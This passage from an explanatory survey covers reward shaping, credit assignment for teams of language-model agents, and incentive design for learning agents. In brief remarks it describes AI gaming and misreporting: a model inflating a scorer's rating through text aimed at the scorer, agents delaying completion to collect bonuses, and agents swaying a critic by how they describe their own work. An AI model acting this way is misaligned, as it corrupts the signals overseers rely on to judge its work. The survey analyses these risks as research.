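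A fourth group of agents received bonuses that were not derived from a potential, including 30 for entering the mismatch state. After the penalty of 10, they still gained 20, twice the reward for matching, and they learned to mismatch. Agents trained with the potential of 15 lost the bonus when they left the state.

Language-model agents can also settle on the worse of two equilibria. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tested them in a stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can safely hunt hares alone. In 90% of the baseline runs, both ended up hunting hares.

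### What the theorem leaves out

A designer may want to change the equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains by defecting, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that giving each agent the sum of both rewards makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium. This creates a different game, and the theorem does not apply because the extra reward is the other agent's reward, which is not a difference of state potentials.

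Such changes are hard to predict. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* mainly studies a different kind of shaping, in which agents influence how others learn, but one experiment also changed the rewards. The experiment gave one agent in a prisoner's dilemma its highest payoff for mutual cooperation and left the other agent's payoffs unchanged. The equilibrium moved to one where the first agent cooperates and the second defects.

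The theorem also applies when the original reward is wrong. In section 1's example of positive feedback, no potential can remove the equilibrium in which all 100 agents crowd onto one server. Shaping might steer the agents away from it while they learn, but removing it requires changing the original reward.

### Potentials that change during learning

A designer may want to update a potential as it learns more about the task. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the guarantees survive if the hint has the form

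F(s, t, s′, t′) = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent entered the two states. The system must record a state's potential on entry and use the same number when the agent leaves. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent enters a state with potential 6, which the designer raises to 8 before it leaves. Subtracting 8 would leave the agent 2 points short, and the hints would no longer cancel.

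Two experiments tested the result with potentials that kept changing. In the first, a single agent in a maze received a new random potential between 0 and 50 at each step. It still learned the shortest route, 41 steps, but more slowly than without the extra reward. The second repeated the coordination game with a safe payoff of 5. Agents without the extra reward learned the best result less than 10% of the time. Agents with random potentials learned it more often and never settled on a mismatch. The random potentials contained no information about the game, so the improvement came from the change in exploration. In another game, the same noise could make the result worse.

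A changing potential is no longer equivalent to a set of initial estimates, because nobody can know the changes in advance. It also doesn't guarantee that the agents will settle. Both multi-agent proofs concern the equilibria and don't establish whether a particular learning method reaches one.

### Combining potentials with difference rewards

Potentials help an agent work out which of its actions mattered, while difference rewards help identify which agent mattered. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) combines them in two ways.

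Counterfactual as Potential (CaP) keeps the system score as the main reward and uses the score without agent i as the potential:

G(s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ(s) = G(s₋ᵢ)

In the server example at 60/40, the potential for an agent on the busy server would be −5,081, the score of the other 99 agents, so the designer does not need to invent a hint. Because the potential changes as the other agents move, CaP relies on the dynamic version of the theorem, which guarantees that the equilibria are the same as when every agent is rewarded with G.

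Difference Rewards incorporating Potential-Based Reward Shaping (DRiP) adds a hint written by the designer to the difference reward:

G(s′) − G(s′₋ᵢ) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

DRiP has the same equilibria as the difference reward, but these may differ from the equilibria of the system score G. The two sets match in a one-shot choice such as the server example, but they can differ in longer tasks if an agent's action affects what the others do later (see section 2). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the combination leaves the equilibria unchanged, but only CaP is guaranteed to preserve the equilibria of G.

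The first test was a beach version of the bar problem, with 100 agents and five sections of beach. A section with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/7), which peaks at seven visitors. The best arrangement puts seven agents on each of four sections and the other 72 on the fifth, for a total of about 10.3. An even spread of 20 per section gives 5.7. The hint assigned each agent to a section in this best arrangement. At the end of each episode, every agent moved to a common final state and gave back its remaining potential. The experimenters ran each method 30 times.

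When agents made one move per episode, DRiP performed best and converged 23.8 times faster than the difference reward alone. The hint contained most of the answer, which makes this speed-up less impressive. CaP did better than G alone but worse than G plus the same hint. With five moves per episode, DRiP was still best, but CaP did better than G plus the hint.

They also tried other hints in the one-move version, including a bad one that encouraged agents to join slightly overcrowded sections. This hint worsened the final result for both G and DRiP, but DRiP with the bad hint still matched G with its best hint, so the difference reward made the agents less dependent on the designer's hints.

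In the second test, four agents started near the centre of a grid and had to observe four points of interest near the corners. Only the best observation of each point counted, and one point, chosen at random, was worth five times as much as the others. The hint only encouraged agents to move away from the centre, so it contained much less of the answer. On a 10 × 10 grid, DRiP again performed best, while the difference reward did no better than a local reward for each agent's own observations. On a 100 × 100 grid where 5% of actions failed, the difference reward did worse than the local reward. Adding the hint to the difference reward raised performance by 196% from that low base and put DRiP ahead of every other method.

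Devlin and colleagues recommend CaP when the guarantee matters and DRiP when performance matters more. Combining the two usually did worse than the difference reward alone, probably because the same information entered the reward twice and added noise.

### Does recent work keep the guarantee?

Recent multi-agent methods often generate the hints automatically. *ARMS* (2026) does this for teams with sparse rewards and formally states when two reward functions have the same Nash equilibria. *MARS-RA* (2026) estimates how much each agent contributed and uses the estimates as potentials that change over time and are zero at the end of the episode. This has the right form, provided the system stores each estimate as the dynamic theorem requires.

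But *MARS-RA* also cites a 2015 result that a designer can safely turn any reward into a changing potential. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that this conversion can change the best policy. A method that relies on the conversion therefore needs a separate proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) has a language model score each state from 0 to 1 and uses the score as the potential for another learner's extra reward. A bad score can then slow learning but should not change the best policy. The paper notes that this protection does not extend to Eureka and Text2Reward, in which a language model writes a general reward function. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise claims no guarantee for its generated rewards, which can include penalties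 for lack of progress. It warns that a bonus at every step can encourage an agent to delay finishing, and that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which route the agent prefers.

When the language model is the learner, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Yang and colleagues say that designers commonly set γ to 1, so the hint is the change in potential. *TACO* (2026) uses this form to train models to use tools. Its potential at each point is the score of a trial answer, so a tool call earns credit if it improves that answer. But the training method also compares groups of attempts and rescales their rewards, which the original proof does not cover. *TACO* therefore calls the theorem a "soundness argument" for its method and claims no guarantee for the whole procedure. *PGPO* (2026) is further from the original theorem. It estimates potentials from groups of attempts that pass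 through the same state and uses the differences to assign credit to individual actions.

*Length Value Model* (2026) recommends fixing a learned potential before training, because the standard guarantee does not directly apply if the potential changes along with the policy. The 2012 theorem covers such changes in principle, but only if the system keeps the potentials it recorded on entering each state. Recalculating them later with an updated model would break the cancellation.

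The condition on final states is a particular problem for methods that judge a complete response. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for the quality of reasoning as its potential. The hints add up to the score of the final response, which the language model can raise by writing text that the scorer rates more highly. The paper states a theorem that the best policy stays the same, but cancellation alone cannot prove this while the final score remains in the sum. Setting the final potential to zero would restore the standard guarantee, but the hints would then add up to zero, and a method that uses only the total for each response would learn nothing from them.

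## How are teams of language-model agents tuned from a shared result?

A team of language-model agents often gets its only reward at the end, when a program or a person checks the finished answer. One agent may have planned the work, another carried it out and a third reviewed it, but all three receive the same mark of "right" or "wrong".

Section 2's methods mostly assume agents that choose from a short list of actions, but a language-model agent's action is a whole message. COMA averages over every action an agent could have taken. Nobody can list every possible message, so a designer can only sample a few alternatives. The messages are also long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts the answer to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Tasks with many turns and outside tools routinely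 take 100,000 to 500,000. If the third turn ruins such a task, a single reward for the whole run penalises dozens of sound later turns just as heavily.

The agents also have different roles, so the value of a message depends on what the others wrote. For example, a reviewer's correction helps if the draft was wrong but does damage if the draft was right.

Text also has advantages. A designer can often restart a team from the middle of its written record, and a language model can read that record and comment on which agent did what. The designer can then use the result to change the agents' weights or their prompts and memories.

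### Two agents, one reward

The simplest way to train the weights gives every agent the team's reward. With two agents, a Thinker and a Solver, it works like this:

1. The Thinker reads a maths question and writes out some reasoning.
2. The Solver reads the question and the reasoning, then writes an answer.
3. A program compares the answer with the known solution and returns 1 or 0.
4. The team repeats the first three steps, say four times in all, on the same question.
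5. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward of the four runs from the reward of each run. The difference is called the advantage.
6. If a run's advantage is positive, the algorithm makes every token that either agent wrote in it more likely. If it is negative, those tokens become less likely.

Comparing runs on the same question in this way is the basis of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method that needs no critic.

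Suppose the Thinker writes padding in four runs, the Solver ignores it, and the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The average reward is 0.75, so the advantages are +0.25, −0.75, +0.25 and +0.25. In the three runs with a reward of 1, the algorithm reinforces the Thinker's padding as much as the Solver's work.

Over many questions these pushes cancel out, because padding is as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one. As long as the Solver ignores the reasoning, the shared reward changes the Thinker's weights at random, without steadily teaching it to pad or to improve.

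### CCPO: the score without the Thinker

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* introduced a method, CCPO, that applies the idea of the difference reward to this problem. For each run of the team, the Solver also answers the question alone, without seeing any reasoning. The Thinker's credit is

Δ = R(team) − R(Solver alone)

This value is +1 if only the team was right, −1 if only the Solver alone was right, and 0 if both were right or both were wrong. It was motivated by results on MATH500 (500 maths problems) and LogiQA (logic questions). With some pairs of models, the Solver was more accurate alone than with its partner, yet a shared reward would have credited both agents equally.

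CCPO rescales the credit in three steps before using it:

- It keeps running averages of the mean and variance of Δ, giving each new batch a weight of 1%, and uses them to standardise Δ.
- It passes the result through the tanh function, which squeezes it between −1 and 1 so that rare extreme values don't dominate.
- It subtracts the average over the runs on the same question and divides by their spread.

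The Solver learns from a mixture of two standardised scores:

g × (team score) + (1 − g) × (score alone)

The weight g is above one half if the Thinker has helped on average and below one half if it has done harm. With an average Δ of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, g is only about 0.55, so the Solver gets a lot of practice working alone.

In a second version, three agents answer independently and vote. CCPO removes one agent's vote, recounts the others and compares the new result with the original. The agents don't have to generate any more text for this, because the other answers already exist.

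### Does subtracting the solo score help?

The Solver's solo answer doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so, as the paper proves, replacing the team reward with Δ doesn't change the average direction of the Thinker's updates. Before rescaling, CCPO can therefore improve on the shared reward only by making those updates less noisy.

It is doubtful that Δ lowers noise in the Thinker–Solver version. The paper's condition for lower noise compares Δ with the raw reward, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average. Suppose the four team rewards are again 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the Solver alone scores 1, 1, 1 and 0. The Thinker's credits are then 0, −1, 0 and +1. The Thinker gets more credit for the fourth run than for the first and third, although all three led to a right answer, only because the Solver happened to fail on its separate attempt. If the team and the Solver alone are each right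 half the time, the variance of the Thinker's signal doubles. The voting version avoids this problem because it holds the other agents' answers fixed, as a difference reward should.

For the Solver, CCPO changes more than the noise, because it adds a reward for answering alone. The results on MATH500 suggest that this matters. The paper compares CCPO with ReMA, an earlier method that trains both agents on the joint reward, and with a single agent trained by GRPO. It also tests the CCPO-trained Solver with the Thinker's reasoning left blank. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

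| Model | One trained agent | ReMA team | CCPO team | CCPO Solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.8 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.2 | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.0 | 78.0 | 79.4 | not reported |

CCPO beats ReMA with all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 points (5 to 11 problems). But with Llama and the larger Qwen2.5 model, the CCPO Solver alone does slightly better than the whole ReMA team, so most of CCPO's lead with those two models may come from a stronger Solver rather than better credit for the Thinker. The Thinker seems to matter with the smallest model, where removing its reasoning lowers the score by 4.6 points.

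The paper's figures don't support its claim to also perform best on unfamiliar tests. Across four models and six maths tests, CCPO did better than ReMA in 13 comparisons and worse in nine, with two ties (counting a blank entry as zero). On AMC23, a set of competition problems, CCPO scored 15 points higher than ReMA with the smallest Qwen model but 12.5 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B. Swings that large suggest chance plays a big part, and the tables give only one figure for each setting, without showing the spread across repeated training runs.

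In the voting experiment, three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B answered LogiQA questions. A single untrained agent scored 31.6%, and three untrained agents voting together scored 37.0%. Training on the shared reward raised the voting score to 43.5%, and training with CCPO raised it to 45.0%. Most of the improvement over a single agent came from voting and shared-reward training, while CCPO's individual credit added 1.5 points.

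The paper also includes a convergence theorem for the case where one agent learns at a time while the others stay fixed. If each update improves an estimate of performance by enough and changes the agent's behaviour only a little, the team's expected reward never falls and so settles at some value, though not necessarily a good one. The paper calls the theorem idealised because GRPO tends to keep updates small but does not ensure either condition.

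### Is a trained team better than one trained agent?

On MATH500, the CCPO team beat the single trained agent by 2.4 to 4.8 points. The shared-reward team beat it by about 3 points with three of the models, but by only 0.2 with Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen2.5-7B, the single agent beat the CCPO team on three of the six tests, lost on two and tied on one.

The comparison favours the teams, because each team has two separately trained models and writes more text per question. CCPO also generates a solo answer for every team answer during training, though according to the paper its total training time was only slightly longer than ReMA's. A fair test would give the single agent as much computation as the teams, for example by letting it answer each question several times and taking the most common answer.

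Zhang reports larger gains for SHARP, which estimates Shapley credit by sampling groups of agents. SHARP improved on single-agent baselines by an average of 23.7% and on multi-agent baselines by 14.1%. Zhang warns against ranking methods by these figures because the papers use different models, tasks and budgets.

Joint training can also fail outright. Agents that handle different kinds of work can have very different average rewards. If one averages 0.2 and another 0.8, subtracting a common average of 0.5 makes most of the first agent's attempts look bad and most of the second's look good, however good each attempt was. Zhang reports that this mismatch made ordinary multi-agent GRPO unstable enough to diverge. Zhang's method, Dr. MAS (February 2026), compares each agent's rewards with that agent's own average, which kept training stable and raised accuracy on maths tasks by 5.6 points.

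### Replacing a message instead of an agent

Removing an agent measures the value of having it on the team, but the designer may want to know whether a particular message was better than others the agent could have sent. *The Trace Is the State* proposes a method, C3, that measures this directly. C3 goes back to the moment before a message, has the same agent write several alternatives, and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the others.

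The estimate is unbiased if the written record contains everything that affects what happens next, as it does for a team that only exchanges text. The record is not enough if an agent has changed something outside it that the designer can't restore, such as a live website.

C3 allows a check on learned critics similar to Moghaddasi's wildfire replays in section 2. In a team of two agents, ranking the alternatives using four reruns per message gave a correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 separate reruns. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so 0.69 is close to the best possible. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29.

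Over five training runs, a two-agent team trained on C3's credit scored 8.28 points higher on MATH500 than one trained with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score. C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO, a method with a learned critic, because C3 regenerates only the text after the message it is testing.

The cost becomes a problem in longer tasks. If a message gets B reruns, spread equally over n alternatives, the variance of the noise in its credit is

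σ² × n² ÷ [B(n − 1)]

where σ² is the variance of the reward for a given message. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters when the total budget is fixed. Take a task that succeeds half the time, so that σ² is 0.25. Sixteen reruns of one message, four for each of four alternatives, give a standard error of about 0.29 on a credit that can range from −1 to 1. Spreading the same sixteen over eight messages leaves two reruns for each, and the error rises to 0.71. A designer with such a budget would learn very little about any single message. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), another survey, names this growth in cost as the method's main limitation. C3 was also the only method in its collection that estimated the value of individual messages by intervention. The training gains come from a team of two, though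 the noise formula held in teams with up to 10 decision points.

### LangMARL: feedback as text

Designers who can't change a model's weights, for instance because they rent the model from another company, can still change its input. Earlier methods did this using feedback on the team as a whole. Reflexion has agents write reflections on past failures and keep them in memory, and TextGrad uses written criticism to edit the prompt. If the feedback shows only that the team failed, an agent that did well may rewrite its instructions because of a teammate's mistake.

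Yao, Da and colleagues (2026), in *LangMARL*, tried to prevent this by writing separate feedback for each agent. Their system makes four kinds of call to a language model after the team has played several episodes:

1. A critic reads the full record of each episode and describes how each agent helped or hindered the result.
2. A second call turns each comment into a proposed change to that agent's instructions. Yao and colleagues call this a "language gradient".
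3. A third combines an agent's proposals from different episodes, keeping the advice that recurs and dropping the rest.
4. A fourth rewrites the agent's instructions.

The agents then act on their new instructions, each seeing only its own part of the situation. In one example from the two-player cooking game Overcooked, the team fails to deliver a soup. The critic finds that one player was setting out plates while the other, the cook, waited for an onion. The first player's revised instructions are to attend to what the cook needs next.

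Separate instructions could also help with the two servers, because they could move just ten agents, while a shared note can move all 100. But the number of calls grows with the team. With 20 agents and five episodes, one round of updates takes 100 comments, 100 proposals and 40 further calls.

Yao and colleagues tested LangMARL on three text benchmarks using GPT-3.5-turbo, and on two games using GPT-4o-mini. In Pistonball, between 10 and 20 pistons, each seeing only its own surroundings, have to move a ball along together. The scores below are averages after five rounds of updates, next to those of the best of the seven competing methods on each task:

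| Task | LangMARL | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 60.2 | 59.1 (Reflexion) |
| MATH | 56.0 | 53.8 (TextGrad) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 73.2 | 70.1 (Reflexion) |
| Overcooked, ring-shaped kitchen | 184.4 | 163.8 (TextGrad) |
| Pistonball, 10 agents | 37.2 | 33.5 (TextGrad) |
| Pistonball, 20 agents | 22.9 | 14.3 (TextGrad) |

LangMARL came first on every task, leading by 5% to 13% across the five Overcooked kitchens but by only one to three points on the text benchmarks. Both models were old by 2026, and a stronger model may gain less from advice or write better advice. Yao and colleagues also tested other models, including Gemini 3 Flash, in two of the kitchens, where LangMARL kept its lead over the best competitor.

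Giving all the agents the same team-level feedback lowered the scores in both games. This is better evidence for crediting agents individually than the comparison with other systems, because the rest of the method stayed the same. In the programming task, two agents that began with identical roles gradually divided the work, with one writing code and the other reviewing it.

Extra episodes kept improving the results in programming, but the scores of large Pistonball teams levelled off. Yao and colleagues suggest that too many episodes can reinforce a bias in the instructions. They say the method's main weakness is long tasks, such as software projects with hundreds of steps, because the critic has to trace the result back through too many events.

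### What stands in for a guarantee?

LangMARL has no convergence guarantee. The word "gradient" is an analogy, since a small edit to the instructions may have a large effect, and following the advice may not raise the score. Yao and colleagues instead show learning curves that rise over a few rounds. A designer can check for improvement by testing each new set of instructions on fresh tasks and going back to the old set if the score falls.

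Such a test can catch a harmful edit, but it doesn't show whether the critic blamed the right agent. Zhang proves that a written record can be insufficient to determine even whether an agent's credit is positive or negative. Suppose an agent calls a tool on half of its tasks, based on something the record omits, and every task succeeds. If those tasks needed the tool and it would have done no harm on the others, the tool helps on average. If those tasks would have succeeded anyway and the tool would have made the others fail, it hurts on average. The records are identical in both cases, so a critic that only reads them has to guess, and agents might learn to influence its guess by how they describe their own work (see section 8).

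Replay can supply the missing evidence here too. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* applies it to prompts.

The 2026 paper's method, CREDIT, takes candidate instructions from an existing prompt optimiser and replays tasks with matched alternatives, such as asking another agent for information or acting without it. Asking earns credit only if the answer improves the later reward by more than the penalty for asking. The agents' weights stay the same, but credit now depends on the replay results rather than a reader's interpretation.

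### A small field

Zhang's survey covers work from January 2024 to the end of July 2026 and includes 69 papers, of which only six are classed as multi-agent. It sorts methods by the unit that receives credit (a token, a segment of text, a turn or an agent) and by how they calculate it. It also separates core methods, which directly change how the final result becomes credit, from "boundary" methods, which supply a closely related signal. The six multi-agent methods are:

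| Method | Source of an agent's credit | Category |
|---|---|---|
| M-GRPO | Results of different team line-ups, then a comparison of each agent's own runs | Core |
| SHARP | Sampled Shapley values, combined with the team reward and a score for tool use | Core |
| MAPPA | An AI evaluator's score for every action | Core |
| Dr. MAS | Each agent's rewards compared with its own average | Core |
| LLM-MCA | A language model's written assessment, converted into a number | Boundary |
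| QLLM | A program, written by a language model, that calculates the credit | Boundary |

The count is somewhat low because Zhang discusses CCPO and C3 mainly among methods that assign credit to single turns. Including both would raise the total to only eight.

Few of these results have been tested thoroughly. Zhang checked 42 of the core papers in detail, and of the 27 that dealt with agents or teams, only nine reported repeated training runs. Most methods also lack a convergence guarantee for the full training procedure. The open problems Zhang lists include assigning credit for useful messages between agents and the amount of computation that counterfactuals require in large teams.

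## Can a designer change the incentives while the agents are learning?

Most of the training methods described so far use a reward rule that the designer fixes in advance. In the outer loop from section 1, the designer instead changes the incentives while the agents learn. This is unavoidable with agents that never stop adapting, such as people and firms.

This creates a problem with two levels. Let θ stand for the incentives, such as a toll or a tax schedule, and x*(θ) for the behaviour that the agents would eventually learn if θ stayed the same. The designer wants the θ that makes

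G(x*(θ))

as high as possible. At any moment, though, it can only measure the score of agents that are still on their way to x*(θ).

Suppose server 1 overheats and its operator wants 40 of the 100 jobs there instead of 50. A toll of 20 on server 1 would achieve this, because 40 units of waiting plus the toll equal the 60 units of waiting on server 2. But suppose the agents close only a tenth of the remaining gap each round. One round after the toll starts, server 1 still has 49 jobs. An operator who mistook this for the full response would conclude that each unit of toll moves only 0.05 jobs, and would raise the toll to 200. Once the agents had adapted to the new toll, server 1 would be empty.

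Past data can mislead a designer in a similar way. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) cites the Lucas critique from economics, which holds that past data do not capture how people will change their behaviour in response to a new policy. The designer has to predict how the agents will learn to respond to new incentives, or wait and observe what they do.

### Waiting for the agents to catch up

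A designer who waits runs the outer loop much more slowly than the inner one, which control theorists call a separation of timescales. In the toll example, the agents complete 90% of their response in 22 rounds and 99% in 44. In the mathematical version, the designer's step size shrinks faster than the agents'. The agents then face nearly constant incentives, and the designer sees agents that have nearly finished learning, so a proof can treat the two loops separately.

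Waiting for the agents to settle before each change in incentives is slow, since trying 50 tolls for 44 rounds each takes 2,200 rounds. It also works only if the agents do settle, and learners can keep cycling even under fixed rewards. In a game with several equilibria, their final behaviour depends on where they started as well as on the incentive parameter θ.

Research on adaptive incentives often assumes that the agents have already finished learning. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) has a planner learn the agents' preferences from their responses while it sets their incentives. The planner learns only from responses that vary smoothly with the incentive, so it learns nothing from an agent that is already doing as much as it can. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) estimates the agents' costs from the Nash equilibrium they reach under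 each incentive.

An agent's preferences are harder to infer while it is still learning, because it also responds to past incentives. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a designer who wants to know how much an agent prefers action A to action B. The designer could raise the payment for B until the agent switches, but a learning agent may take many rounds to respond to a payment that is large enough. Suppose A is worth 0.2 more per round, and the agent favours whichever action would have earned more in total so far. After 100 rounds, A leads by 20. If the designer now pays 0.5 per round for B, B gains only 0.3 per round on A and needs 67 rounds to catch up. A designer who gave up after ten rounds would wrongly conclude that 0.5 was too little.

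### Paying agents to reach a better equilibrium

A designer doesn't need to predict how the agents will learn if the desired action is the best choice whatever the other agents do. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) showed that making it the best choice can cost very little per round in the long run.

In this model, the same game repeats for T rounds. The designer, called a mediator, watches the play and can add payments to the agents' rewards but cannot fine them. It knows the game and has picked a target, which for now is a Nash equilibrium in which every agent plays a single action with certainty. Steering succeeds if both the average payment per round and the gap between the actual outcomes and the target outcome approach zero as T grows.

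They assume only that the agents are no-regret learners. An agent's regret is the total reward of the best fixed action in hindsight, minus the total the agent earned. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, typically in proportion to √T, so its average regret per round approaches zero. Many standard algorithms have this property, and the designer does not need to know which one an agent uses.

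With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1, the payment to each agent in each round is:

- α, a small bonus, if every agent played its part of the target
- 1 + α if this agent played its part but some other agent did not
- nothing if this agent did not play its part

If the other agents play their target actions, an agent's own target action is already a best response because the target is an equilibrium, and the bonus puts it ahead by at least α. If any of the others deviates, the target action might earn up to 1 less than another action before payments, but the larger payment makes up the difference and still leaves the target action ahead by at least α.

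Suppose two agents must choose between an old communication protocol and a new one. They each get 1 if both use the new protocol, 0.5 if both use the old one, and 0 if they differ. Both are using the old one, so neither gains by switching alone. The designer sets α to 0.1:

| Agent's own choice | Other agent's choice | Reward without payment | Reward with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 1 | 1.1 |
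| Old | New | 0 | 0 |
| New | Old | 0 | 1.1 |
| Old | Old | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The new protocol is now better in both cases. An agent that switches first receives 1.1 from the designer, but once both have switched, each receives only 0.1 per round. The designer could drop the 0.1 in this game, because the agents would still prefer the new protocol. The bonus is necessary in games where an agent at the target would do equally well with another action.

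### How fast the payments shrink

An agent loses at least α in every round in which it does not play its part. If its regret is at most √T, it can do this in at most √T/α rounds. With two agents, the average payment to each is then at most

α + 1/(α√T)

The first term is the bonus, and the second covers rounds in which the other agent deviates. A larger bonus makes the agents stop deviating sooner but costs more once they have stopped. The best compromise is α = T^(−1/4), which makes the limit 2T^(−1/4). The average payment per agent is then at most 0.2 over 10,000 rounds and at most 0.02 over 100 million. The limit on each agent's total payment still rises, from 2,000 to 2 million.

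The guarantee is much weaker for large groups. If each of 100 agents independently deviates in 1% of rounds, at least one of any given agent's 99 colleagues deviates in 63% of rounds, and the designer then owes that agent the larger payment. For 100 agents whose regret is √T, the theorem guarantees only that the average payment per agent will be below 0.4 after 100 million rounds, which is 40% of the range of ordinary rewards.

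### When steering is impossible

A fixed total budget is not enough, however large. Zhang, Farina and colleagues proved this with a coordination game that has a good and a bad equilibrium. The agents play the bad equilibrium unless the payments would make one of them want to leave it. Each time that happens, they choose actions that cost the designer more than half a unit, so with a budget of B it can happen at most 2B times. The agents still satisfy the no-regret condition, because a finite number of mistakes does not affect the long-run average.

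Payments that shrink to zero on average also cannot always steer agents to an equilibrium in which they randomise. The proof uses a game in which two agents gain by matching and the designer wants them to mix their choices evenly. At every step, the agents can find an equilibrium of the game with payments in which they either don't mix evenly or the designer must pay them a substantial amount. The designer can solve this problem by also sending each agent a private recommendation. The target action is then to follow the recommendation, and the recommendations supply the randomness.

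Games with several moves pose another problem if the designer sees only the moves agents made, and not what they would have done at points the game never reached. An agent may most need encouragement at some of those points. In a version of the stag hunt, the designer can avoid overpaying at the good equilibrium only by encouraging a hunter at a point the game rarely reaches, so the payment there has to be very large. For any fixed limit on the payment per round, there is a game in which steering fails even if the agents have no regret at all.

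Steering becomes possible again if the limit can grow in proportion to T^(1/8), where T is the number of rounds. But the guaranteed bound on the average payment then falls only as T^(−1/8), so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds. In experiments, however, a constant limit of 8 or less was enough to steer one standard type of learner to the exact equilibrium in most of the games tested.

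### Targets that need a payment every round

Payments can fade only because the target is an equilibrium, which the agents have no reason to leave once they reach it. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) considers designers who want an outcome that is not an equilibrium. Two agents decide whether to invest, without knowing whether the state of the world is good or bad. The designer knows the state, can send a public signal about it, and wants both agents to invest every time.

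Suppose the two states are equally likely. An agent that declines gets 0, and one that invests alone gets 0.2. If both invest, each gets 0.3 in the good state and −0.7 in the bad one, for an average of −0.2. An agent that always invested alongside the other would have a regret of 0.2 per round, because it could have declined every time. So a no-regret learner won't keep doing this unless the designer pays it at least 0.2 per round on average, for as long as the game lasts. Signals about the state can't remove the need for these payments, since they don't change the average loss from always investing.

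Yorulmaz and colleagues propose a payment large enough to make investing worthwhile in every state, which here means more than 0.7. (The paper's printed condition is missing a minus sign.) If the designer keeps the state secret, slightly more than 0.2 is enough, because agents that know only the average would invest for that amount.

The overheating server has the same problem. If the operator cannot charge a toll on server 1, it can pay agents 20 units each to use server 2. The jobs again split 40/60, but the operator pays 1,200 units every round, whereas the toll would have collected 800. If it stops paying, the agents drift back to 50/50.

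A lasting payment can still be worthwhile. Zhang, Chen and colleagues measure the designer's success as its benefit minus its payments, and calculate the best long-run average it can achieve against no-regret learners. In some games, achieving that average involves paying in every round, because the better behaviour is worth more to the designer than the payments.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also tested a one-off information phase before the repeated game. The designer commits to a rule for its signals, the agents work out their best joint response, and they start learning from that response instead of choosing at random. The part of the regret bound that this changes is

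4√ln(1/π) + 2√ln(K/δ)

where π is the initial probability of the best action, K is the number of actions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With two actions and δ = 0.05, raising π from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers this expression from about 7.2 to 4.2, or by 41%. The agents approach the target faster, which their simulations over 50 runs also showed. But the bound on the gap still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it still takes four times as many rounds, and the designer still has to make the constant payment.

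### When the designer does not know what the agents want

The 2023 steering method requires the designer to know every agent's rewards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues removed this requirement by having the designer play against the agent, repeatedly adjusting the payments to minimize what the agent can gain by choosing well. If action A is worth 0.2 more to the agent than action B, the designer ends up paying 0.2 more for B, which makes the agent indifferent. The designer can therefore infer the agent's preferences from the average payments over many rounds, though not from any single round.

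The number of rounds this takes grows with the number of joint actions, which is about 10³⁰ for our 100 agents. They also proved that some such dependence is unavoidable if the designer knows nothing about the game's structure.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extended the approach to games with several moves, where the designer sees only the path the play took. The method alternates between learning the agents' preferences, calculating the best target and steering the agents towards it. The gap to the target shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) and the average payment as T^(−1/8). The 2023 paper had left open whether a designer could find the best target while steering with so little information. This method does so under one extra assumption.

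The assumption is that each agent learns separately in every "context", a label the designer attaches to a round. If the designer chooses a new label, the agent has no memory of earlier payments and so can't respond to them. A program could work this way, but a person would probably remember last week's payments whatever label the designer put on today's.

### Two designers that learned

A designer can also be a learner itself. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) introduced an agent, LIO, that learns how to reward others. Its incentive function takes its own observation and the others' actions and returns a reward for each of them. Training works like this:

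1. The agents play, and LIO hands out rewards.
2. The recipients update their policies using their ordinary rewards plus LIO's.
3. The agents play again with the updated policies.
4. LIO works out how a small change in its incentives would have changed the recipients' updates, and how that would have changed its own result. It adjusts the incentives accordingly.

The fourth step lets LIO predict the agents' learning instead of waiting for it. An ordinary learner that treated giving a reward as another action would be penalised for it immediately but benefit only after the recipient had learned. The basic form of LIO requires the recipients' policies and learning rules, but LIO can also estimate these from the recipients' behaviour.

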